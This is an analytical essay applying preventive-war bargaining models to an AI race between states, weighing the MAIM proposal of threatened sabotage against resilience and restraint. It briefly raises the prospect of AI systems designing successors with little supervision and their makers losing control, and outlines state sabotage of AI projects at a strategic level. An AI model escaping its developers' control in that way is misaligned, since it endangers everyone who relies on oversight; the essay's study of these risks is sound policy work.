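D is the declining state and R is the rising state. In each period they divide a stake worth 1, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it from then on. D's chance of winning is *p* now and *p*′ later. If they fight, D loses *C_D* and R loses *C_R*, measured as shares of the stake. The weight on the future, *d*, runs from 0 to 1. At 0.9, D gives a tenth of the total weight to the present period and the rest to all later periods together.

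If D attacks now, it can expect *p* − *C_D*. If it waits, the most R can do for it at once is to hand over the whole stake, which is worth 1 − *d*. R cannot credibly promise as much for later. Once it is strong it can expect (1 − *p*′) − *C_R* from a war, so it will not accept less than that in peace, which leaves at most *p*′ + *C_R* for D. D therefore attacks if:

*p* − *C_D* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p*′ + *C_R*)

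The numbers below are illustrative. In the first row, *d* is 0.9, D's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Each of the other rows changes one thing from the first.

| | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | D's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, sudden shift | 0.40 | 0.28 | Attack |
| The shift has only an even chance of happening | 0.40 | 0.46 | Wait |
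| War costs D 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | Wait |
| The same decline takes four equal steps | 0.40 | 0.48 | Wait |

In the second row, D can hope for 0.2 in later periods if the shift happens and 0.6 if it doesn't. The average is 0.4, which gives D a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. D would attack only if it thought the shift was more than two-thirds likely. In the last row, R has time to concede enough to prevent an attack. It can give D the whole stake for four periods and 0.2 after that, and R would never do better by fighting.

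When the future counts for almost everything, the condition for D to attack simplifies to *p* − *p*′ > *C_D* + *C_R*. The sum on the right is what the two sides save by not fighting, which Powell calls the bargaining surplus. He found that war follows when power shifts by more than this amount within a single period.

These figures favor peace because they assume that R, once strong, gives D as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's own version, R demands as much as D will tolerate without fighting. With these numbers, D would end up with nothing after a sudden shift, so it would attack in every row of the table, though in the last row attacking is only slightly better than waiting. The formula therefore gives the point beyond which D attacks even if it expects R to concede as much as it credibly can. Below that point, D's choice depends on how it expects R to behave once strong.

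The same reasoning applies to preemption. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's result, a state that lets its adversary strike first in effect accepts a large and rapid shift in power. According to Fearon, no peaceful settlement will hold if the advantage of striking first, measured as the extra chance of winning, exceeds the two sides' combined war costs. Attacking would then be a dominant strategy. He doubts that leaders have faced such an extreme case. He finds none who thought that one side would always want to attack, even in July 1914, when leaders exaggerated the advantage of striking first. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make other disputes harder to settle.

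### Attacking the leader's AI programme

Writers on AI describe three different temptations as striking first. A state that is behind may want to attack the leader's programme. The leader may want to use its advantage before others catch up. Either may want to deploy a powerful system before it knows the system is safe, which is reckless but not an attack.

The temptation to attack a leader fits the model best. A country that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and military cooperation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that AI would remove even this weak check because nobody could punish a state that had a decisive strategic advantage. In the model, such a state would be sure to win later at almost no cost, so *p*′ and *C_R* would both be close to zero. Peace would then be worth only 0.10 to D in the first row of the table,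 and D would attack unless war cost it more than 0.4. The essay puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at more than 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, peace would be worth 0.37 and D would only just prefer to attack. An even chance is therefore enough to make D attack when the feared outcome is total domination, though it was not enough in the table's second row.

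The shift would be sudden if AI systems took over designing better AI systems, which would then design better ones still. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this process, often called an intelligence explosion, could give one state a decisive advantage very quickly. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also report sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

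*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. Advocates of the programme assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove either assumption, but argue that if both are true, China and Russia must regard an American project as a threat to their existence, especially if it could neutralise their nuclear weapons. American statements would add to their fear. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and has written of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

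An all-out nuclear attack on the United States would be about as dangerous to the attacker as the AI project it was meant to stop. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a smaller attack: cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or perhaps a few tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker would be betting that the United States also wanted to avoid a nuclear war and would limit its response. The attacker would have to act before the AI system was finished, because the argument assumes that nothing could deter the system's owner afterwards. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but its purpose is preventive. They also cite a simulation game about an AI race in which states that fell behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence because players in such games do not put a real country at risk.

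Their most original point is about spying. Rivals can steal research from a badly protected American project and keep up, so the United States gains little from racing. Strong security prevents this but gives rivals more reason to attack. It also tends to concentrate the work in fewer places, which makes the project an easier target.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to escape this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide the project, but a project of that size would use a great deal of electricity and equipment, and many researchers would know about it. Or the rivals might believe that they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could slow down for safety without risking defeat. Supporters of a crash programme, however, often say that a lead would give the leader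 time to slow down for safety.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage stresses how little time leaders might have. The Cold War settled into a rough balance only after years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries. By contrast, Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, and that a government that saw a point of no return approaching might strike on incomplete information. The advantage it feared could be a weapon or, Brundage adds, a very large gap in economic growth. Like Katzke and Futerman, he writes of "preemptive war", though the attack he describes is preventive.

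### Using a lead before it fades

In both Fearon's and Powell's models, a state that is still pulling ahead has no reason to attack. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that such a state gains by keeping the peace while its power grows. They object that weak but rising states have gone to war anyway, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The models are therefore not a complete guide to how a rising power behaves.

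Once the leader expects others to catch up, it becomes the declining state. Suppose its probability of winning a war is 0.8 today but only 0.5 after its rival catches up, with *d* and the costs as before. Attacking is worth 0.70 and peace at most 0.64, so it attacks. If war cost it 0.2, attacking would be worth 0.60 and it would wait. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show that a leader with a good chance of winning may have a weaker motive to attack than a laggard facing collapse.

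An AI lead could fade quickly because rivals can copy methods, buy more chips or steal a finished model. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If those analysts are right, a trailing country has less reason to attack, but the leader has more reason to hurry.

It is less clear how the leader would use its advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a comfortable lead. It could then use part of that lead to make superintelligence safe and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues say he seems to assume that China would not launch a preventive war before the United States had superintelligence, and that the United States could then either frighten the Chinese government into agreement or disarm and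 overthrow it with acceptable losses. Overthrowing it would be a first strike, while frightening it would be coercion. A leader might well prefer coercion because its own losses would be smaller, but coercion would require an advantage that the other side could see and believed in.

The American atomic monopoly is the best historical test, and it is evidence against a strong temptation to strike first. But it is an imperfect test because the United States was also demobilising after a world war and had too few bombs to guarantee a quick victory.

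### Deploying an unsafe system first

An essay on AGI and deterrence from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses "preemption" in a different sense, to mean launching an unfinished and unsafe AGI before a rival can launch one. The essay argues that the winner's monopoly would last almost indefinitely and be fatal for the loser. This puts the United States and China in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is dangerous but are more afraid of coming second. Nobody in an ordinary market would build a product that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but the essay argues that both countries will build it when the prize is the world, because the winner alone gets the prize while everyone shares the risk of extinction.

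This argument needs another step, because a state that is destroyed along with its rivals has still lost everything. Katzke and Futerman supply it with an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The United States also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and that this would be as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China kept control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because 10 is less than 20. If the chance of losing control were 50 per cent, the Lowy essay's figure, the same government would go ahead only if it thought a disaster caused by a rival was more likely than that and believed that launching first would stop the rival.

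Katzke and Futerman use a simple game to argue that neither side has to race. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching what the other does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine.

The result depends on the payoff of 2 assigned to a side that races alone. If that payoff were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, as the Lowy essay argues. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect even the winner to face a serious risk of war, of losing control of its own AI system, and of domestic dictatorship by whoever commands that system. A government that discounts those risks will put the payoff higher, which makes racing more attractive. The temptation to race may be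 the most likely of the three to prevail, because a government can give in to it without ordering an attack, and perhaps without noticing that it has made a choice.

### Does AI meet these conditions?

In the model, a state has reason to attack when it foresees a large, sudden drop in its power and thinks it can bear the losses of a war. AI may not create all these conditions at once.

The size of the shift depends largely on whether nuclear deterrence survives AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence to give anyone a decisive military advantage. If Fearon is right that well-protected arsenals will survive AI, D can still refuse the demands that matter most to it, and *p*′ does not fall close to zero. The shift could still be large on lesser issues, such as trade or influence over neighbouring countries, but the cost of war would be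 larger relative to those smaller stakes.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Katzke and Futerman agree that if AI improves gradually, other countries can develop their own systems and stay roughly level. Industrialisation showed that a state does not have to be first to benefit from a general-purpose technology. In the table, too, spreading the same decline over four steps kept the peace, provided that R was generous. But even a slow shift can lead to war. Powell argues that a state may also fight when the cost of arming forever to deter a rival exceeds the expected cost of fighting to remove the threat. A country that had to keep matching a richer and more inventive opponent might reach that point without any sudden shift.

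D must also see the shift coming, which is harder if the shift is fast. If AI leaps ahead without warning, D has no time to attack, but if the warning comes years in advance, D has time to bargain, spy or build up its own programme. The case for striking first therefore requires a shift that D can confidently predict but can no longer match. Rendall and colleagues think attack would become much more likely if a rival's leading AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Otherwise, D is more likely to be in the situation described in the table's second row. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, similarly argues that rivals would be hard to reassure if they were very confident that the United States would gain and abuse a decisive advantage, but that those who are unsure may never become worried enough to start a war.

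Even so, Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a war would follow. Policymakers have never dealt with superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

The first of these reasons may be weakening. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But governments do not yet act as if they believed this literally. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would make little sense if it expected the winner to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues also see no clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, though they warn that American talk of a race could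 change that.

The doubt about nuclear weapons is stronger, because in the model the risk of nuclear war can deter D from a limited strike that would otherwise be worthwhile. In the first row of the table, D attacks only if the war costs it less than 0.22. Suppose a limited strike costs 0.1 but may lead to a nuclear war that costs D as much as the whole stake is worth. A 12 per cent chance of such a war is enough to make D wait. That figure applies when the stake is national survival. If nuclear war would cost ten times as much as the stake, the limit falls to 1.2 per cent. If D instead expects to be totally dominated, so that peace offers it only 0.10, it will tolerate a risk of up to 30 per cent.

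Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept a risk of that kind, and they compare it to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war. The comparison only partly supports them, because President Kennedy accepted that risk without striking first. He chose a naval blockade over an air strike on the missiles.

The model also assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. In Fearon's version, the winner decides the disputed issues in every later period. A raid on data centres would be much less decisive. If the victim could rebuild, the attacker would have suffered the losses of war and might still face the same shift in power a year or two later, against an angrier opponent.

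Fear of a rival's growth can make war more likely even if it doesn't cause one by itself. Fearon doubts that such fear was enough to cause the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But fear of Russia's growth made them much more willing to risk war once a crisis had begun for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger over Taiwan, whose status is disputed and whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese or American government that believed it was losing the AI race might never bomb a data centre, but in a crisis over the island it might take risks it would otherwise refuse.

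## The case for deterring through threatened sabotage

A state that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to attack while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that this threat can act as a deterrent, because governments that know their rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance have little to gain from making one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

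### Why rivals would interfere

The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasise the speed of invention more than any particular weapon. Such a state could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone else could respond to them. They think a state would most likely reach this position through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.

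In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. In 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

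Promises would not reassure the country that was behind, because of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They add a motive for sabotage other than fear of conquest. During a recursion, AI systems would design their successors with little human supervision, and the state that started it might lose control of the result, which would endanger even its allies.

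If Fearon is right that well-protected nuclear arsenals will survive advanced AI, a rival has less reason to fear domination, but it could still fear that the leading state will lose control of its AI. It would have to think this was likely, though, and a government that thought so would presumably slow its own AI work too.

MAIM also assumes that AI projects are easy to damage, because a motive for sabotage would not be enough on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja point to huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, lax security at most laboratories and a fragile supply chain for the best chips. They think fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and slow down any country that tried.

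### The escalation ladder

A government that discovers a dangerous project abroad does not have to start by bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and how far it has got.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly damage it, for instance by spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
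4. Missiles, drones or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or hits targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it also lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI.

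The paper recommends several measures to keep escalation under control. Governments should tell each other what they would do at each step of the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They should build data centres far from cities to limit deaths from a strike. They should also discuss which projects they consider intolerable and agree to inspections carried out partly by AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This reverses Wohlstetter's advice about nuclear forces, because MAIM depends on AI projects staying easy to sabotage.

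Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that MAIM describes the current situation, because states can already sabotage each other's projects and would do so if they felt threatened enough. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates this prediction from the advice that governments should strengthen such a regime. The distinction is useful because sabotage could be likely even if encouraging it would be bad.

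The evidence for the prediction is thin. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet visibly threatened or sabotaged a rival's AI programme to stop it. Perhaps no project has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack, or perhaps governments do not believe in the danger. It is harder to argue that the threat of sabotage is already restraining anyone. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* reports that when a journalist asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead. His answer is weak evidence of what he would do if actually threatened, but it does not suggest that his government feels deterred.

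### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to punish. Once the first strike has landed, retaliation can't save the victim, so strategists have long worried that a leader might see no point in ordering it. Under MAIM the threat is mainly one of denial, because the saboteur aims to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though the standard term is a preventive attack.

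This makes the threat more believable in one way, because a state that carries it out gets the end of the project, or at least the delay, that it wanted. But a government that expects sabotage to work and go unpunished also has little reason to issue a threat and wait. Between nuclear powers, a secure second strike removes the temptation to attack at once.

MAIM is also meant to last for less time than mutual assured destruction, which has to prevent nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence only for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

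Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, clear warning, reliable attribution, and rules that both sides understand. They consider the other three doubtful: that the ability to retaliate would survive, that retaliation would succeed, and that the technology would stay under control.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these tests are irrelevant. MAIM does not require a victim to retaliate, so it does not matter whether the victim could retaliate or knows whom to hit. A project that fears sabotage will be cautious even if nobody could identify the saboteur. This answer is good but incomplete. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival can learn from early sabotage that it has crossed a line, and it cannot learn this from an attack that looks like a software fault. A saboteur therefore has to choose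 between hiding its role and sending a clear message.

### How likely sabotage must be

A simple calculation shows what the threat has to achieve. Let *s* be the chance that rivals sabotage a racing state successfully, and *w* the chance that it wins if they don't. *V* is the value of winning, and *K* is what the state loses if its project is sabotaged. If holding back is worth nothing either way, the state races when:

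(1 − *s*)*wV* > *sK*

Sabotage therefore deters only if *s* is at least *wV* / (*wV* + *K*). Suppose the state has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would lose 20 if sabotaged. *s* must then be above 71 per cent. If the prize is worth 1,000, *s* must be above 96 per cent.

The case for deterrence assumes that rivals would risk war to stop a superintelligence project because the prize is so large, but a prize that large also makes the state pursuing it very hard to deter. MIRI makes this objection too. Sabotage will probably only delay a project, and MIRI doubts that the prospect of delay would discourage a state that hoped to dominate the world or feared being dominated.

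The figure for *s* is the chance that rivals attack multiplied by the chance that their attack works. If the two chances are equal, each must be about 85 per cent for *s* to reach 71 per cent, and about 98 per cent for it to reach 96 per cent. Even if an attack on an AI programme could be that reliable, a rival would also have to be almost certain to try.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the paper for RAND within days, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state loses its programme by halting AI development, much as it would if rivals sabotaged it. This makes *K* small in the calculation, because *K* counts only what the state loses from sabotage beyond what it would lose by halting. If *K* is 2 instead of 20, deterring a state from pursuing even a prize of 100 requires a 96 per cent chance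 of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not require a state to give up AI. Rivals would threaten sabotage only against especially dangerous methods, above all a recursion, and would tolerate slower development. Holding back would then have some value, *H*, and the state would race when (1 − *s*)*wV* − *sK* > *H*. The table shows how high *s* must be to deter the state, again with *w* at 0.5 and *K* at 20.

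| What holding back is worth | Needed if the prize is 100 | Needed if the prize is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30: rivals tolerate slower development | 29% | 90% |
| 0 | 71% | 96% |
| −20: a rival may win instead | 100% | 100% |

The top row supports Hendrycks and Khoja, at least for a moderate prize. A much weaker threat can deter a state that has a profitable and safe alternative to racing. In the bottom row, holding back is as bad as being sabotaged, so racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain. For MAIM to work, each government must therefore believe that its rivals are holding back too, and threats alone can't convince it of that. This is the best argument for the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

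A state can also try again after being sabotaged. Suppose sabotage works 80 per cent of the time and the state gains nothing by holding back. If the prize is worth 100, the state loses more than it gains from an average attempt, so it never starts. If the prize is worth 1,000, each attempt is worth making, and the chance that sabotage stops five in a row is only about 33 per cent.

The threatening state could instead make sabotage more painful. At 80 per cent reliability and with a prize of 1,000, the loss *K* must exceed 125, over six times the original loss. Losing one AI project is unlikely to hurt the rival that much, so the threatening state would have to threaten other things the rival values. MIRI points out that this moves MAIM from denial to punishment, which strategists usually consider more likely to escalate.

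The calculation assumes that leaders decide by expected value alone, which may make MAIM look less effective than it is. MIRI accepts that governments are often more cautious than this, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the gamble's expected value was positive. But MIRI also thinks fear of a rival could make them more reckless than usual.

### Where the red line lies

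A red line is the point at which a state says it will respond. According to MIRI, it must meet three conditions: the rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing it, other states can monitor it, and they can explain clearly where it is. Hendrycks and Khoja draw theirs at a recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help.

Critics object that a line drawn at a recursion comes very late. Hendrycks and Khoja cite one critic, David Abecassis, as saying that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a response. They answer that most projections range from months to years. If a recursion proved too fast, they say, inspections would allow states to enforce an earlier line.

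It is also unclear when a state has crossed the line. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can grow gradually. A government willing to attack a laboratory where AI did all the research might hesitate if AI did 95 per cent of it, though the danger would be almost the same. The rival can exploit this by advancing in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. MIRI adds that developers can't isolate the forbidden skill, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after the main training ends.

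In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO has not said exactly when it would shoot one down, but he thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew NATO would never do so.

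These examples show that a state can deter without saying exactly how much provocation it will accept. They are less helpful when the state can't tell whether the provocation has happened. A national blackout or a fighter jet over Estonia is easy to notice, but a laboratory that hands over its last research tasks to AI might look unchanged from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

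Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the plan for getting them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to force rivals to accept inspections, yet a state can't make a convincing threat until it can see what the rival is doing. Espionage could provide that information while laboratories are badly protected. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want laboratories to protect their models from terrorists, and security good enough to stop terrorists may shut out some foreign spies too. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the very highest level of laboratory security so that rivals can still see in, although any government would find that policy hard to defend in public.

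MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to detect than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But an earlier line would mean banning more, including much that is useful and harmless, which makes holding back less attractive. In the table, better monitoring might raise *s*, but a lower *H* would also raise the level *s* has to reach.

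### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM is that the victim can deter the sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which warned that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines work, but it also counts against them, because if it protects the power grid from foreign hackers, it may protect American data centres too.

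Threats of small acts of sabotage are more credible than threats of large ones. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, even when little is at stake. They accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a provocation, but expect this to change as officials grasp the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this phrase describes the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening to stop that pursuit is self-defence.

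Norms can change, but the comparison with Iran supports the case for threatened sabotage less than its proponents suggest. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas the United States and China both already have them. Governments have usually been reluctant to attack a programme when they feared a large war in return. The United States left China's nuclear programme alone in the 1960s, and North Korea built its bomb despite years of American warnings.

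Delaney thinks that escalating gradually could convince a doubtful rival that the threat is serious. The United States might dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. The warning would be harder to dismiss after a cyberattack and then damage to a data centre. But each step also gives the victim time to harden its projects and threaten retaliation, and may convince it that giving in would look weak.

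### The temptation to strike early

Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence might sabotage a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but blame the danger on the race rather than on MAIM. They think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do nothing to cooperate. They argue that their proposals at least give governments a way to talk and a series of limited steps.

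MAIM's proponents are right that fear of a rival's future power could lead to an attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. But they also recommend keeping AI projects vulnerable, and vulnerable targets tempt attackers. Schelling's work suggests that the danger depends on whether striking first would prevent the other side from retaliating. Usually it would not, because a country whose AI project has been sabotaged can generally still sabotage the attacker's, as a supporter of MAIM notes in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article. It also keeps its nuclear weapons. The attacker gains time but does not disarm its opponent. This would change if sabotage came to depend on having the best AI, because the first strike might then remove the other side's ability to retaliate.

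A state that can sabotage a rival's project today may expect to lose that ability once the rival has moved its chips underground or spread them over many sites. It then has a reason to attack before that work is finished, even if the project is still harmless. The same supporter suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. Construction is at least easier to see than a recursion. But a country might bury its data centres only because it feared attack, and under this rule doing so would provoke one. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening as evidence of hostile intent if the rival also refused inspections and negotiation, which would sometimes be fair but sometimes a disastrous mistake.

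### Unequal vulnerability

The countries involved are not equally exposed to sabotage, though the word "mutual" suggests they are. Russia has little to lose from retaliatory sabotage because its AI industry is weak. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project because it can't hope to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that such a country might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Theft could make an attack less likely because a stolen model narrows the gap without destroying anything, but a country without enough chips could do little with the model.

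The escalation ladder also differs between countries. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike on the United States that Americans would know was non-nuclear. China would therefore have a gap between cyberattacks or covert sabotage and a launch that might look like the start of a nuclear war. American bombers and cruise missiles can hit Chinese data centres with conventional weapons, though that would also be extremely dangerous.

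Most importantly, the leading country has more to give up. According to Wildeford and Delaney, accepting MAIM would mean preserving the present balance of power and giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear understandings between the two sides. The supporter in the comments accepts that this alternative is plausible, though destabilising. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. They may be right, but they will persuade an American government only if it believes that China would attack despite the promised retaliation.

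### How likely is the whole chain?

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates each one on the assumption that the steps before it have happened. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will use sabotage to delay the American programme by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives the whole prediction a chance of about 25 per cent. The same estimates imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China sabotages the programme and the United States refuses to back down.

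These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how demanding MAIM is. An American president who shared them would see a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage. Even if a six-month delay were enough to defeat the project, that chance would be below the 71 per cent needed for deterrence when the prize is 100 and holding back is worth nothing, though above the 29 per cent needed when rivals tolerate slower development. With a prize of 1,000, it would be too low in every row of the table.

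It is harder to say whether governments should want MAIM to work. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown by both countries, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. The choice among them depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one feels about a future shared with China. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape control without a long pause may accept a considerable risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks the technical problem is manageable will not.

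The September 2025 essay is the closest Hendrycks has come to a revision. It puts more weight on negotiation and inspections than the name MAIM suggests, and treats sabotage as leverage for reaching agreements that states could enforce. Two of the RAND critics have since proposed other ways to promote stability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt.

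## The case for resilience and restraint

Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller worry that MAIM relies on rivals standing ready to attack each other. They would rather remove the reasons for attacking. A government considering an attack compares it with leaving things as they are, so its rival can try to make the attack look worse or peace look better.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that fear of a rival's AI would start a war only if leaders also decided that force was a good response. They usually decide against it, since war is rare even though hostility between states is common. He adds that China may not want to attack American AI. It might let American companies do the pioneering work, then steal the results and count on putting them to use faster.

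### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller calls his first strategy "protect and preempt". A state can hide and harden its AI facilities, shoot down incoming missiles, or spread the work across enough sites, including some in allied countries, that losing any one would not stop it. These measures work even if the adversary believes nothing the state says. But most of them require spending money and slowing AI progress in advance, and an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. The private companies that own most of the American AI industry may also resist the expense.

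Protection is also poor at deterring cheap attacks. An invasion costs so much that a low chance of success usually rules it out, but a cyberattack that costs $1 million and could gain $1 billion is worth trying whenever the chance of success is above one in a thousand, unless the attacker expects to be punished. The "preempt" part of the strategy means destroying the adversary's means of attack before it can use them. If the United States or China did this to the other, it could start the war that preemption was meant to prevent.

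"Threaten and respond" is deterrence by punishment. Mueller thinks this may be cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But a threat to damage the attacker's own AI industry would not be enough, because a state that was losing the race might gladly sacrifice its AI projects to destroy the leader's. Threats of greater harm are harder to believe, and an attacker that expects to stay hidden may ignore them. However, Mueller adds that an attack small enough to hide will probably do less damage.

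He mentions that a state could make its threats more credible by putting likely targets near civilians, which would make a strike on those targets more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite.

"Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan, whose leaders saw little hope in peace and went to war with the United States in 1941 out of desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. The United States could offer joint research between American and Chinese firms, be more open about its plans, or deliberately leave its AI facilities open to attack, as MAIM's supporters propose. The strategy's weakness is that reputations change slowly, and a suspicious government will notice whatever confirms its suspicions. Because states can also withdraw rewards, Mueller prefers benefits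 that continue as long as the other side behaves well.

Mueller expects governments to combine the three strategies, but they sometimes conflict. A state cannot both harden its data centres and leave them exposed as a gesture of goodwill, and sharing technology may help a rival attack. He favours measures that help one strategy without undermining another, such as better methods of identifying attackers and a more resilient AI industry. He thinks resilience hardly threatens anyone because it adds little offensive power. That is true for a rival that fears invasion, but one that fears American superintelligence may see a well-protected project as one it can no longer stop.

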